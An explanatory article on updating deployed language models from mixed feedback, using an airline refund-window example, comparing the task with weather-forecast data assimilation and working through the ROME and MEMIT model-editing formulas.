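# Updating deployed AI models from mixed feedback while keeping them consistent

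## What it means to update a deployed model

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people are already using. Updating it means changing its behaviour after release, usually because somebody has found a mistake or the world has changed since training. Corrections come from many sources at once. Users rate and rewrite answers, specialists overrule them, automatic tests fail, and companies and legislatures change their rules. A single model has to incorporate all this mixed feedback, and its answers should still agree with one another.

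Suppose an airline runs a customer assistant built on a language model, and the airline cuts its refund window from 30 days after purchase to 14. The airline can announce the change in one sentence, but updating the assistant is harder, because the old window also affects answers in which nobody mentions a number of days. Most of what the assistant does also has nothing to do with refunds and should not change.

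### Weights, training and release

A language model is a neural network that calculates, from the text so far, which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. The calculation uses a huge set of numbers called weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes a weight as the strength of one connection in the network, random at the start and then adjusted during training until the outputs become useful. A great many weights contribute to the answer "30 days", and the same weights contribute to other answers, so no single weight holds the refund window as a spreadsheet cell would.

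Developers train a model in stages. They first pretrain it on an enormous quantity of text, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Later stages turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and keeps to a certain manner. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of research on updating language models, sorts the work by stage into continued pretraining, continued fine-tuning and continued alignment, which here means fitting behaviour to people's preferences. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are versions of the weights that they can test, release, or restore if a newer version has problems.

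Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the output the developer wants. The training program measures the probability the model gives that output, calculates a small change to each weight that would raise it, applies the changes and moves on to the next examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

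Reinforcement learning can update a model without a reference answer. The model produces several outputs, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the higher-scored ones more likely. One common version, GRPO, draws a group of answers to the same question, compares each score with the others in the group, and adjusts the weights to favour the better answers while limiting how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. The result depends on the quality of the scores. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight update methods on one model with 8 billion weights. Of the methods that retrain the weights, GRPO worked best when facts had changed, but it lost accuracy on a stock-prediction task where the signal was mostly noise.

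Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release, so a user who praises an answer does not change them. When a model seems to remember last week's chat, it is because the provider saved text in a database and added it to the model's input. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, defends freezing the weights in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." The practice also preserves the model's mistakes until someone corrects them.

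### Where corrections come from

Corrections differ in how often they are right, how soon they arrive, how many situations they apply to, and whether the person giving them has the authority to decide the matter. The entries below describe typical cases, and exceptions are common.

| Feedback | Reliability | Delay | Coverage | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Low for any single vote | Seconds | Wide, but only users who bother to vote | Over their own satisfaction |
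| User edits | Better, since editing takes effort | Minutes | Tasks with a draft to edit, such as letters or code | Over the user's own document |
| Written complaints | Good on what went wrong, poor on why | Hours to weeks | Failures that upset someone | Little |
| Expert corrections | High within the field | Days to weeks | Few cases | Strong on professional questions |
| Rule changes | Clear in wording, less so in meaning | Often known in advance | Every case under the rule | Final for those whom the rule binds |
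| Automatic tests | Repeatable, and as good as the test | Minutes | Whatever someone wrote a test for | As much as the developer grants |
| New facts | As good as the source | Minutes to months | One fact and all that depends on it | That of the source |

Feedback also varies in how much information it contains. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods on a scale from those that keep a written critique whole to those that reduce it to a single number. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) gives three examples of feedback on a maths problem: a statement that the solution is incorrect, the same statement with the correct answer (7/25), and a step-by-step assessment of the working. Longer feedback can still be wrong, and a model trained on critiques may learn to follow the bad ones too.

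Users leave plenty of feedback as they work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that one edit supplies three kinds of training signal. The edited text is an example to imitate, the two versions show which one the user preferred, and the amount of rewriting can serve as a score. Replies in conversation are harder to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got mixed results when they trained on them in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

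Authority matters most when the signals disagree. After the airline's change, a customer who asks for a refund on day 20 and is correctly refused may well click thumbs-down, and an automatic test from last year will fail because it expects a refund. A developer who counted the rule, the rating and the test as equal votes would bring back the old window. But the rule has more authority than the other two, so the new window stays and the test needs rewriting. The rating is evidence about the airline's policy rather than about its assistant.

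Rules also have gaps. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a research test in which an airline assistant reads its policy as text and a program can check the booking database at the end. The policy bars flight changes in basic economy but lets those passengers change cabin, so it is unclear whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds both readings defensible. The answer key forbids the manoeuvre, and two models, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, lost marks for finding it. The shorter refund window has a similar gap, because a customer who bought a ticket the week before the change might have 14 days or 30. Somebody at the airline has to decide which applies, since no update method can supply that answer.

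### Where a correction can go

A developer can put a correction in any of four places, the smallest of which is a few of the model's weights. Model editing calculates a change to selected weights that is meant to alter one fact. In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) timed five editing methods at 5 to 38 seconds per fact on an 8-billion-weight model.

Further training, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, spreads the correction over many more weights. It suits traits like tone or caution, which can't be stated as a single fact.

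A full retrain trains a new model from scratch on the old data plus the new. Transformer calls this expensive and slow. It also doesn't guarantee that the new model will drop outdated information. If ten thousand old web pages in the training data give the window as 30 days, the new model will learn that figure unless someone removes or outweighs those pages.

The remaining option is to put the correction in text that the model reads before it answers, such as standing instructions, a policy document, or a database that the system searches for relevant passages (retrieval-augmented generation). This leaves the weights unchanged, and staff can read the correction, change it in a minute, or remove it. It works only if the right passage reaches the model and the model follows it, even where its weights favour the old answer. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026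 commentary, sets out the optimists' case that text alone could be enough if a model could hold six months of job experience in the text it works from.

Real products use several of these places together, and a correction in one leaves old versions in the others. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot and website gave contradictory versions of one rule, whatever the cause. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022 while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. According to a summary by the Canadian law firm Lerners, the chatbot said customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travel. It also linked to an Air Canada page whose policy excluded retroactive claims. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep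 its chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages, as CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reported.

### Three requirements

A correction to a deployed model has to hold, propagate, and stay local. It holds if the assistant gives the new answer when a customer asks directly, when the customer words the question differently, and after later updates that could erase the correction. It propagates if everything that follows from it changes too, and it stays local if unrelated behaviour remains the same. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) divides the first requirement into reliability (the corrected question itself) and generalization (its paraphrases), and calls propagation portability.

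Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define propagation in terms of an edit's ripple effect, the set of facts that the model must add, change or delete so that its knowledge matches the world after the edit. They call the size of that set the edit's severity. For example, if Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may also change. A model edited to reflect his new team may not make these further changes, which a football fan would infer unprompted.

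Suppose an airline shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14. Its assistant must now refuse a customer who asks for a refund on a ticket bought 20 days ago, a request it used to grant. The request doesn't mention either limit, so the assistant has to compare the 20 days with the new limit itself. Only requests from days 15 to 30 can show whether the update worked, because the answers on other days, such as day 10 or day 40, are the same as before.

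The form letter sent with each ticket gives customers "a month to change your mind", a phrase that a search for the number 30 would miss. The assistant also used to say, correctly, that its own airline was more generous than a rival with a 21-day window. It must now say that the rival is more generous, although nothing about the rival has changed.

The update must not change the baggage rules or any other 30 in the system, such as the 30 dollars per passenger that travel insurance costs in the policy Barres and colleagues wrote for their test. It can also easily damage the model's tone. The obvious training examples for a shorter window are refusals, and a model trained on several hundred of them could become curt with people who only want to choose a seat.

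An update must also preserve facts about the past. If the airline refused a refund on day 20 last year, that customer has a fair complaint, because last year's tickets still have a 30-day refund window. *History Matters* (2023) included this requirement in its definition of an edit by giving every fact a start date and an end date, so that the new fact is added to a timeline with the old one.

### Why propagation and locality pull against each other

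When a model is trained on a corrected sentence such as "the refund window is 14 days", many different settings of its weights can produce that sentence equally well but give different outputs elsewhere. If a customer asks for a refund on day 20, the assistant would refuse under some of these settings and grant it under others. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) calls this non-identifiability and concludes that fitting the target gives no direct guarantee of generalization.

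What happens elsewhere depends on how much the answers share. In simplified form, one layer of the network represents a question as a list of numbers, k, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W. An update adds a table of changes, Δ, so the result for the corrected question moves by Δk. A neighbouring question has its own list, k′, which overlaps with k to some degree a and otherwise differs by a remainder e, so that k′ = ak + e. Its result moves by

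Δk′ = aΔk + Δe.

When the overlap is large, the neighbour gets much of the same push. This is useful if the neighbour is a request on day 20 and harmful if it is a question about last year, and the formula does not distinguish between them. A developer can choose Δ so that Δe cancels the push for questions on a protected list. But when two questions have nearly the same representation, e is tiny, so Δ must be large to cancel the push, and a large Δ disturbs other answers.

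Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both propagation and locality in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with an edit did so, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. One method, GLAME, did best on both measures, so better propagation need not bring an equal loss of locality, though GLAME still made more than half of the facts it should have preserved wrong.

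Last year's refund window is about the worst case, since it differs from this year's only in the date. Huang, Zheng and colleagues found that, at the layers where editing methods make their changes, a model represents a subject almost identically whether the question concerns the old date or the new one (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 is identical direction). In their tests of real-world changes on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the best earlier method got both the current and the historical answer right for only 19.4% of records, even though the researchers had supplied both answers. Their own method, which fits one change to both dates together and relies on later layers to tell them apart, reached 37.4%.

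Damage from an update tends to be worst on topics close to the target. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model and found that accuracy fell most on nearby topics and less on distant ones. But *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found right answers turning wrong up to five links away from an updated fact. A locality test for the airline should therefore cover cancellation fees and rebooking before unrelated facts such as the capital of France.

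Storing updates as text avoids changing the model's shared weights, but an update can still make the model worse on facts that haven't changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* used successive monthly copies of Wikipedia to separate facts that had changed from facts that had not. GEPA, a method that automatically rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the best-scoring version, did better than any other method on the changed facts, but its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 (on a scale from 0 to 1). GEPA was rewarded only for results on the changed facts and never saw the stable ones.

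## Weather forecasting, where physics keeps a corrected state consistent

Weather forecasters have combined model output with mixed measurements since the 1950s, and they have a full theory of how correcting one number should change the others. Their models represent the atmosphere as a list of numbers called the state, which includes temperature, pressure, humidity and wind at every point of a global grid. In data assimilation, forecasters combine new observations with the model's prior estimate to produce one corrected state, from which the next forecast starts.

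Observations alone cannot determine the state of the atmosphere. Fowler (2026), in *Building blocks of Data assimilation*, a training lecture at the University of Reading, says the state typically consists of around 100 million numbers, while there are around a million observations. Many different states fit the same observations, so forecasters also need the prior estimate and some knowledge of how the quantities they measured relate to the ones they didn't.

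### From forecast to corrected state

Forecasters usually get the prior estimate by running the model forward from the last corrected state, typically by 6 or 12 hours, to the time of the new observations.

Next, forecasters compare this prior estimate with the readings, which is difficult because the instruments measure different things. A thermometer measures temperature, which is a variable in the model, but satellites, which supply over 90% of the data, measure radiation from a whole column of air. Forecasters therefore calculate what each instrument would read if the prior estimate were true, and subtract that from the actual reading.

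How far to move a forecast towards a new observation depends on the likely errors in both. *Introduction to Data Assimilation* (Fisher, 2015) starts with the example of estimating a room's temperature from a guess, based on an hour-old measurement, and a new thermometer reading. If V is the variance (the average squared error) of the guess and W is that of the reading, the best estimate moves from the guess towards the reading by a fraction V/(V + W) of the gap. If the variances are equal, the best estimate is halfway between the two, and its variance is half that of either one.

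For a whole atmosphere, forecasters look for the state x that makes this cost as small as possible:

J(x) = (x−b)ᵀB⁻¹(x−b) + (y−Hx)ᵀR⁻¹(y−Hx)

- x is a candidate state, written as a column of numbers.
- b is the prior estimate, which forecasters call the background.
- y is the column of observations.
- H is the observation operator, which converts a state into the readings it would produce.
- B is a table of the prior's errors. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and the other entries hold covariances, which are positive when two errors tend to go in the same direction.
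- R is the same kind of table for the observations.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing.

The first term grows as the candidate moves away from the prior, and the second grows as it moves away from the readings. Each term measures distance relative to the errors that forecasters expect, so missing a precise reading costs more than missing a rough one. (Textbooks usually put ½ in front of both terms, which doesn't change the answer.) If the errors average zero and follow a bell curve, the state with the lowest cost is also the most probable one. When H is linear, a formula gives it directly:

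x = b + K(y−Hb), where K = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ+R)⁻¹

The gain K multiplies the difference between the actual and expected readings to give the correction. Its factor BHᵀ contains the covariances between the measured quantities and everything else in the state, and these covariances extend the correction to places without measurements.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose the state has only two numbers and the forecast gives them as (10, 20). Each has an error variance of 4, and the covariance of their errors is 3, so if the first is too low, the second probably is too. An instrument measures only the first number and reads 14, with an error variance of 4.

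The reading is 4 higher than expected. HBHᵀ + R is 4 + 4 = 8, and BHᵀ is the column (4, 3), so K is (4/8, 3/8). The corrections are 4 × 4/8 = 2 and 4 × 3/8 = 1.5, so the new state is (12, 21.5). The second number rises by 1.5 although no instrument measured it, and its variance falls from 4 to about 2.9. If the covariance were zero, K would be (4/8, 0) and the second number would stay at 20.

The cost function gives the same answer:

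| Candidate state | Cost of leaving the prior | Cost of missing the reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (14, 20) | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| (12, 20) | 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| (12, 21.5) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Changing the first number alone is expensive, because B makes it unlikely that the forecast was wrong about only one of them.

Forecasters can often derive a covariance, such as the 3 in this example, from physics. Fowler uses the thickness of a layer of air, which increases with the layer's mean temperature because warm air expands. Here the first number is the temperature and the second is the thickness, in units where one extra unit of temperature adds 0.75 units of thickness. A temperature variance of 4 then gives a covariance of 0.75 × 4 = 3. Correcting the temperature by 2 also corrects the thickness by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, as before.

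If a second, less precise instrument also measures the first number and reads 10, with a variance of 12, the reading of 14 gets three times the weight of the reading of 10. Their weighted average is 13, with a variance of 3. The gain becomes (4/7, 3/7) and the corrected state becomes about (11.7, 21.3).

This works only if the instruments' errors average zero and are independent of one another. Suppose a faulty calibration standard makes both read 2 too high. Their combined reading of 13 is then also 2 too high, but the formula still gives it a variance of 3. About 1.1 of that bias ends up in the first number and 0.9 in the second. More instruments with the same fault would increase the error in the state. A hundred readings with a variance of 4 each would combine to a variance of 0.04, the gain for the first number would rise to 0.99, and nearly all the bias would go into the state.

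Massart (2025), in *Assimilation Algorithms*, illustrates the difference between bias and random error with a patient's temperature. The forehead reads 37.5°C, while one armpit reads 36.0°C and then 36.3°C. Repeating the armpit measurement would average out the small variation but leave the gap of more than a degree. Forecasters can enter random errors that instruments share as covariances in R. If the two instruments in the example had an error covariance of 3, their combined reading would be 13.6 with a variance of 3.9, so the second would add almost nothing. Forecasters have to remove a constant bias separately, because R covers only random errors. If the readings are on average higher than the forecast, either could be biased, so forecasters need other evidence to tell which.

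### Richardson's forecast and the need for balance

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson showed in 1922 how badly a forecast can go when its starting values don't fit together. According to Lynch's *Richardson's Marvellous Forecast*, he spent about two years on the arithmetic while serving as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War. Using observations from 20 May 1910, he calculated that the surface pressure at a point in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, but the actual pressure hardly changed. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1013 hPa.

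Richardson's initial winds and pressures were out of balance. In the equations, as in real air, this imbalance produces gravity waves, fast oscillations that have little effect on the weather hours later. Richardson calculated how fast the pressure was changing at one instant and multiplied by six hours. A modern chapter with the same title as his book, *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, compares this to forecasting the tide from a single ocean wave. If the water rises by a metre per second as the wave comes in, six hours at that rate would raise the sea by about 20 kilometres.

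Decades later, Lynch reported a computer reconstruction of the forecast in *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling*. With Richardson's own data, the program also gave a pressure change of 145 hPa. Lynch then passed the data through a filter that removes fast oscillations, and the change fell to less than 1 hPa, so Richardson's equations had been sound. According to American Scientist, the filter altered the observed values only slightly but in a coordinated way.

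The most important relation between wind and pressure is geostrophic balance. Air starts to move from high pressure towards low, and the Earth's rotation deflects it to the right in the northern hemisphere and to the left in the southern. Well above the ground and away from the equator, the two effects nearly cancel, so the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure, and it blows harder where the lines are closer together. A forecaster who corrects the pressure map can therefore calculate how the winds should change. This approximation works best for large weather systems in the middle latitudes and is weak in the tropics.

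Forecasters gradually came to use balance in their corrections. In 1954, Gilchrist and Cressman proposed starting from an earlier forecast, which became the prior estimate. Cressman's method of successive corrections, published in 1959, moves the value at each grid point towards the surrounding observations, gives closer ones more weight, and repeats this over smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. The weights depend on distance rather than on how the errors in different quantities are related.

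The forecast models of the time used simplified equations without gravity waves, so a slightly unbalanced starting state did little harm. In the early 1970s, forecasters adopted fuller equations that include these waves. If a correction changed the pressure without a matching change in the wind, the new models turned much of the correction into gravity waves and lost it. Fisher traces the word "assimilation" to this problem, because observations had to enter the model in a form it could absorb.

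The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used optimal interpolation from 1979 to 1996. This method takes its weights from error statistics, as the gain formula does, but corrects the globe in separate boxes, using only nearby observations for each. ECMWF replaced it with 3D-Var, a variational method that minimises J for the whole globe at once. A later version, 4D-Var, searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits observations spread over several hours, so the correction depends partly on the equations of motion.

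The table B would have about 100 million rows and as many columns, far too many to store, so forecasters replace it with a series of calculations. *Background Error Covariance Modelling* (Chrust, 2026), an ECMWF lecture, describes these calculations. Forecasters use a correction to the rotating part of the wind to calculate the pressure pattern that would balance it, then use that pattern to calculate a temperature. Separate terms account for the part of each quantity that isn't in balance.

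Forecasters test B by feeding in a single observation and looking at everything that changes. A temperature reading should change the wind as well as the temperature nearby, above and below. If B spreads corrections too widely, they smooth away real features, and if B lacks the balance relations, the wind does not respond. In a language model, the first fault would be a failure of locality and the second a failure of propagation.

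### What a language model lacks

Some of this has a counterpart in a language model. The current weights can serve as the prior and the feedback as the observations. H means running the model and predicting how a user or a test would respond to its output. Developers can penalise large changes to the weights, much as the first term of J penalises distance from the prior. Some model edits are calculated in a way that resembles the gain. But nobody knows what values B and R should have for a language model.

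B describes how far the prior estimate is likely to be from the true state. The atmosphere has a true state even where nobody measures it, but a language model has no true weights. No known equations separate valid weights from invalid ones, so if the airline's assistant states the new 14-day window but still grants refunds on day 20, the weights themselves wouldn't reveal the contradiction. Running the model wouldn't remove the contradiction either, whereas unbalanced air moves back towards balance on its own.

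A developer could instead define the state as the model's answers, so that the stated refund window and the decision on day 20 would have a covariance. Forecasters estimate covariances partly by running many slightly altered copies of their system and recording which quantities vary together. A developer could train several versions of the assistant and compare their answers in the same way. But this would measure how the answers currently vary together, and the developer needs to know how they should. If past updates to the window never changed the decision on day 20, the estimated covariance would be close to zero, and an update that relied on it would again fail to correct the decision.

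The errors in R are a separate problem. Forecasters don't know their errors exactly either, and Chrust describes several indirect ways to estimate them, such as comparing a 24-hour and a 48-hour forecast for the same moment. Forecasters can also check the estimates, because the differences between readings and forecasts should have a covariance of about HBHᵀ + R. These methods usually assume that the observation errors are independent of the forecast errors. This is reasonable for a thermometer, which is no less accurate on days when the forecast is wrong.

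User feedback often breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the window is 30 days, and the customer later marks "30 days" as correct. The rating repeats the assistant's error. If the prior and the rating each have a variance of 4 and their errors are identical, combining them leaves the true variance at 4, but the formula gives 2 because it treats the errors as independent. Feedback also changes when the model does, so last month's measurement of how reliable ratings are may be based on answers the assistant no longer gives.

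Forecasters also find out soon whether they were right, because they can check a forecast for the next day against that day's pressure readings. Some feedback on language models can be checked in a similar way. Code runs or fails, and the airline can look up its own policy. But no later measurement will settle how gently an assistant should refuse a refund to someone who has just lost a relative. Collecting more ratings gives a developer a more precise estimate of what the raters prefer, but if the raters share a bias, the estimate will still contain it, just as averaging the two instruments that both read 2 too high gives a result that is 2 too high.

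One objection to this comparison is that logic and arithmetic do constrain what a model may assert. A short program could detect the assistant's contradiction, because 20 is more than 14. These constraints are stricter than geostrophic balance, which holds only approximately for real winds.

Ordinary training does not enforce logical consistency on the weights, though, because the loss that fine-tuning minimises has no term for contradictions between answers. Logical consistency also doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers to change. The assistant would be just as consistent if it went back to a 30-day window and kept granting the refund. In the two-number example, the error variances determine how far each number should move, but for the refund window somebody has to specify in training that the new rule has more authority than the old answers.

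### Weather models that learn from data

Many recent weather models are neural networks. They don't contain the physical laws as equations, as Higgs (2026) explains in a data assimilation blog post, so they have to learn patterns from past weather. According to *The convergence of machine learning and data assimilation in Earth system science* (Arcucci, Healy and colleagues, 2026), they can outperform the best physics-based models on many key quantities when both start from the same state. But that starting state still usually comes from conventional data assimilation, and purely data-driven methods struggle to enforce physical constraints.

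Stephen Penny, head of weather at the ocean-data company Sofar Ocean, is harsher about networks that map observations directly to a corrected state. In *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*, Penny (2026) calls this approach "Deep Cressman". Like Cressman's method, it fills gaps by interpolation, but a modern network produces sharp, detailed weather that looks real. Penny argues that the result is out of balance because the network doesn't account for the link between pressure and wind. He doesn't measure the imbalance in his slides, so this is more an expert's argument than a finding.

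Penny (2025), in the slides *Data Assimilation in a Time of Artificial Intelligence*, cites an experiment by Slivinski and colleagues, who ran several models in a repeated cycle of forecasts and corrections. All the learned models did worse than a fairly coarse physics-based one, and the only one to last beyond 30 days was a hybrid of physics and a neural network. But Penny also mentions FuXi Weather, a learned system that does both correction and forecasting. Its developers report better forecasts than ECMWF's in regions with few observations, such as central Africa, though its corrected states were less accurate than ERA5, ECMWF's standard reconstruction of past weather.

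In *Align-DA*, Sun, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a neural network to prefer good corrected states, with balance as one of the criteria. The network generates many possible states from one prior forecast, and a separate step steers them towards the observations. The researchers generated 32 candidates at a time and scored each on how close it was to ERA5, how accurate a 48-hour forecast from it would be, and how well its winds fitted geostrophic balance. Real winds are never perfectly balanced, so the third score was highest for a candidate that departed from balance as much as ERA5 does.

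They then paired candidates from the top tenth on all three scores with candidates from the bottom tenth, and trained the network on 4,000 pairs with direct preference optimisation. This method, which developers also use on language models, makes the preferred output of each pair more likely relative to the other while keeping the network close to its earlier behaviour. The rewards are a soft constraint because they make unbalanced states less likely without ruling them out.

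Training on all three scores brought modest gains, reducing the average squared error of the corrected state by about 3% to 5% and that of the 48-hour forecast by about 3% to 6%. The improvement was smallest where the observations already constrained the result most. Rewarding balance alone raised the balance score from 93.85 to 95.00, compared with 94.19 for all three rewards together, but it made the corrected states very slightly less accurate, a loss Sun and colleagues call statistically insignificant. The lack of improvement in accuracy is unsurprising, because a state can be well balanced and still describe the wrong weather.

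The experiment was also easier than real forecasting. Sun and colleagues simulated the observations by hiding 99% of the ERA5 data, and they expect the method to have trouble with rare, extreme weather. The experiment depended on conventional physics too, because the balance score uses the geostrophic equations and ERA5 is a product of data assimilation.

The airline could copy the method by scoring groups of answers instead of single ones. A program could ask the assistant for the refund window, its decision on day 20 and its comparison with the rival airline, and reward it when all three are correct under the new rule. Training would then favour consistent answers, but only for the relations included in the program.

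## Rewriting a single fact in a model's weights

The best-known model-editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They built it to study how language models store facts, not as a practical method for large-scale training. But many later editing methods use a version of its calculation, and the formula shows which other answers an edit will affect.

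### Finding the layer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer updates by adding the outputs of two components. The attention component brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward component transforms the information at each token separately.

To find the components that matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

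1. The model runs normally and predicts "Seattle", while a program records every hidden state.
2. The program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but restores one hidden state from the first run, and measures how much of the lost probability comes back.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward components in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the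 end of its name.

The layer that matters most for recalling a fact may not be the best one to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that the best layers to edit overlapped with the layers that tracing had identified as important for recall, but didn't match them exactly, so they chose the layers by trial. They cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) as earlier evidence of the same mismatch.

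### The rank-one change

ROME treats W, the table of weights at the end of a feed-forward component, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the input, a list of numbers that represents a subject such as the Space Needle. The value v = Wk is the output, a list of numbers that carries information about the subject to later layers. To edit a fact, ROME finds the subject's key k*, chooses a new value v*, and changes W so that k* produces v*.

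The key also depends a little on the words before the subject, so ROME places the subject after each of 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys.

To find v*, a search program replaces the model's own values with trial values and adjusts them until the new answer becomes likely. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the edited model still describes the Space Needle as a tower while placing it in Paris. The weights have not changed yet.

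ROME then adds this table to W:

Δ = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

- v* − Wk* is the gap between the new value and the old one.
- C is a table that records how strongly each pair of numbers in a key tends to occur together, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is a single number, which scales the change so that k* produces exactly v*.

Every row of Δ is a multiple of the same list, k*ᵀC⁻¹, so Δ is called "rank-one". Many other tables would also turn k* into v*, but this one causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the sampled keys.

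ROME's formula is the same as the forecasters' gain, with C⁻¹ in place of B and an observation error of zero. ROME gets its covariances from Wikipedia text rather than from physics, and it puts most of the change in directions that are rare in that text.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled, which a model can't already have learned as facts. On GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more likely than the true one after every edit, and for 96.4% of rephrased questions. For neighbouring subjects, where the old answer was correct and should have stayed, it remained more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every edit, but the old answer remained more likely for only 40.4% of neighbouring subjects.

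These results cover short answers. Park and Jo found that about 98% of CounterFact's new answers are a single token, while "14 days" takes more than one. They also found that editing became much less reliable as answers grew longer in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Reliability fell less in ordinary left-to-right models.

An edit can also introduce unsupported details. In one example from the ROME tests, after an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as a collaborator of the physician Joseph Lister and the inventor of the first vaccine. Neither detail was part of the edit, and neither follows from a career in medicine.

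### How an edit reaches other answers

The formula for Δ also gives the effect of an edit on any other key k. Its output moves by

Δk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction on the right measures how similar k is to the edited key. If it is 1, the output for k changes as much as the output for the edited key, and if it is 0, the output for k does not change.

Suppose that keys in the airline's assistant have two numbers, values have one, and W = (30, 10). The assistant handles three questions:

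- The refund window has the key (1, 0), so its output is 30. The airline wants 14.
- The exchange window, for swapping one ticket for another, has the similar key (0.8, 0.6). Its output is 0.8 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 30, and it should stay at 30.
- A refund request on day 20 has the key (0, 1) and the output 10. Later layers grant the refund when this output is above zero, so it should now fall below zero.

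If C is the identity table I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the fraction is the first number of the other key. The refund window has to move by −16, so Δ = (−16, 0). The exchange window moves by 80% of that, −12.8, and falls to 17.2 days. None of the change applies to the request on day 20, so the assistant still grants the refund.

A more realistic C doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the two numbers in a key tend to be large together, so C has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Then Δ = (−16, 8), which protects the exchange window better but moves the decision on day 20 in the wrong direction.

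| Question | Key | Before | Wanted | After, C = I | After, correlated C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund window | (1, 0) | 30 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Exchange window | (0.8, 0.6) | 30 | 30 | 17.2 | 22 |
| Refund on day 20 | (0, 1) | 10 | below 0 | 10 | 18 |

How much the edit affects another prompt depends on how similar the keys are, not on what the new refund window implies. Real keys have thousands of numbers, and the formula describes only one layer. An edit can still change an implied answer in another way, for instance if the assistant writes out the refund window before it decides, but the calculation of Δ does nothing to ensure this.

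Lionel Messi's team and his birthplace have the same key if the text before his name is the same, because a left-to-right model calculates the key at the end of the name, before it processes the rest of the question. The fraction is then 1 for both facts, so ROME has to rely on v* to carry the new team without disturbing the birthplace, and on later layers to pick out the right fact.

Two sentences with different subjects have different keys, even when they state the same fact. Meng and colleagues give the example of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which need separate edits.

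### Batches of facts and protected facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. For a single layer, the change is

Δ = E K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ is a table with one column for each new key, and E = V₁ − WK₁ contains the gaps between the new values and the old outputs. C₀ is an average over existing keys, as in ROME, multiplied by a number (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the edit protects old facts.

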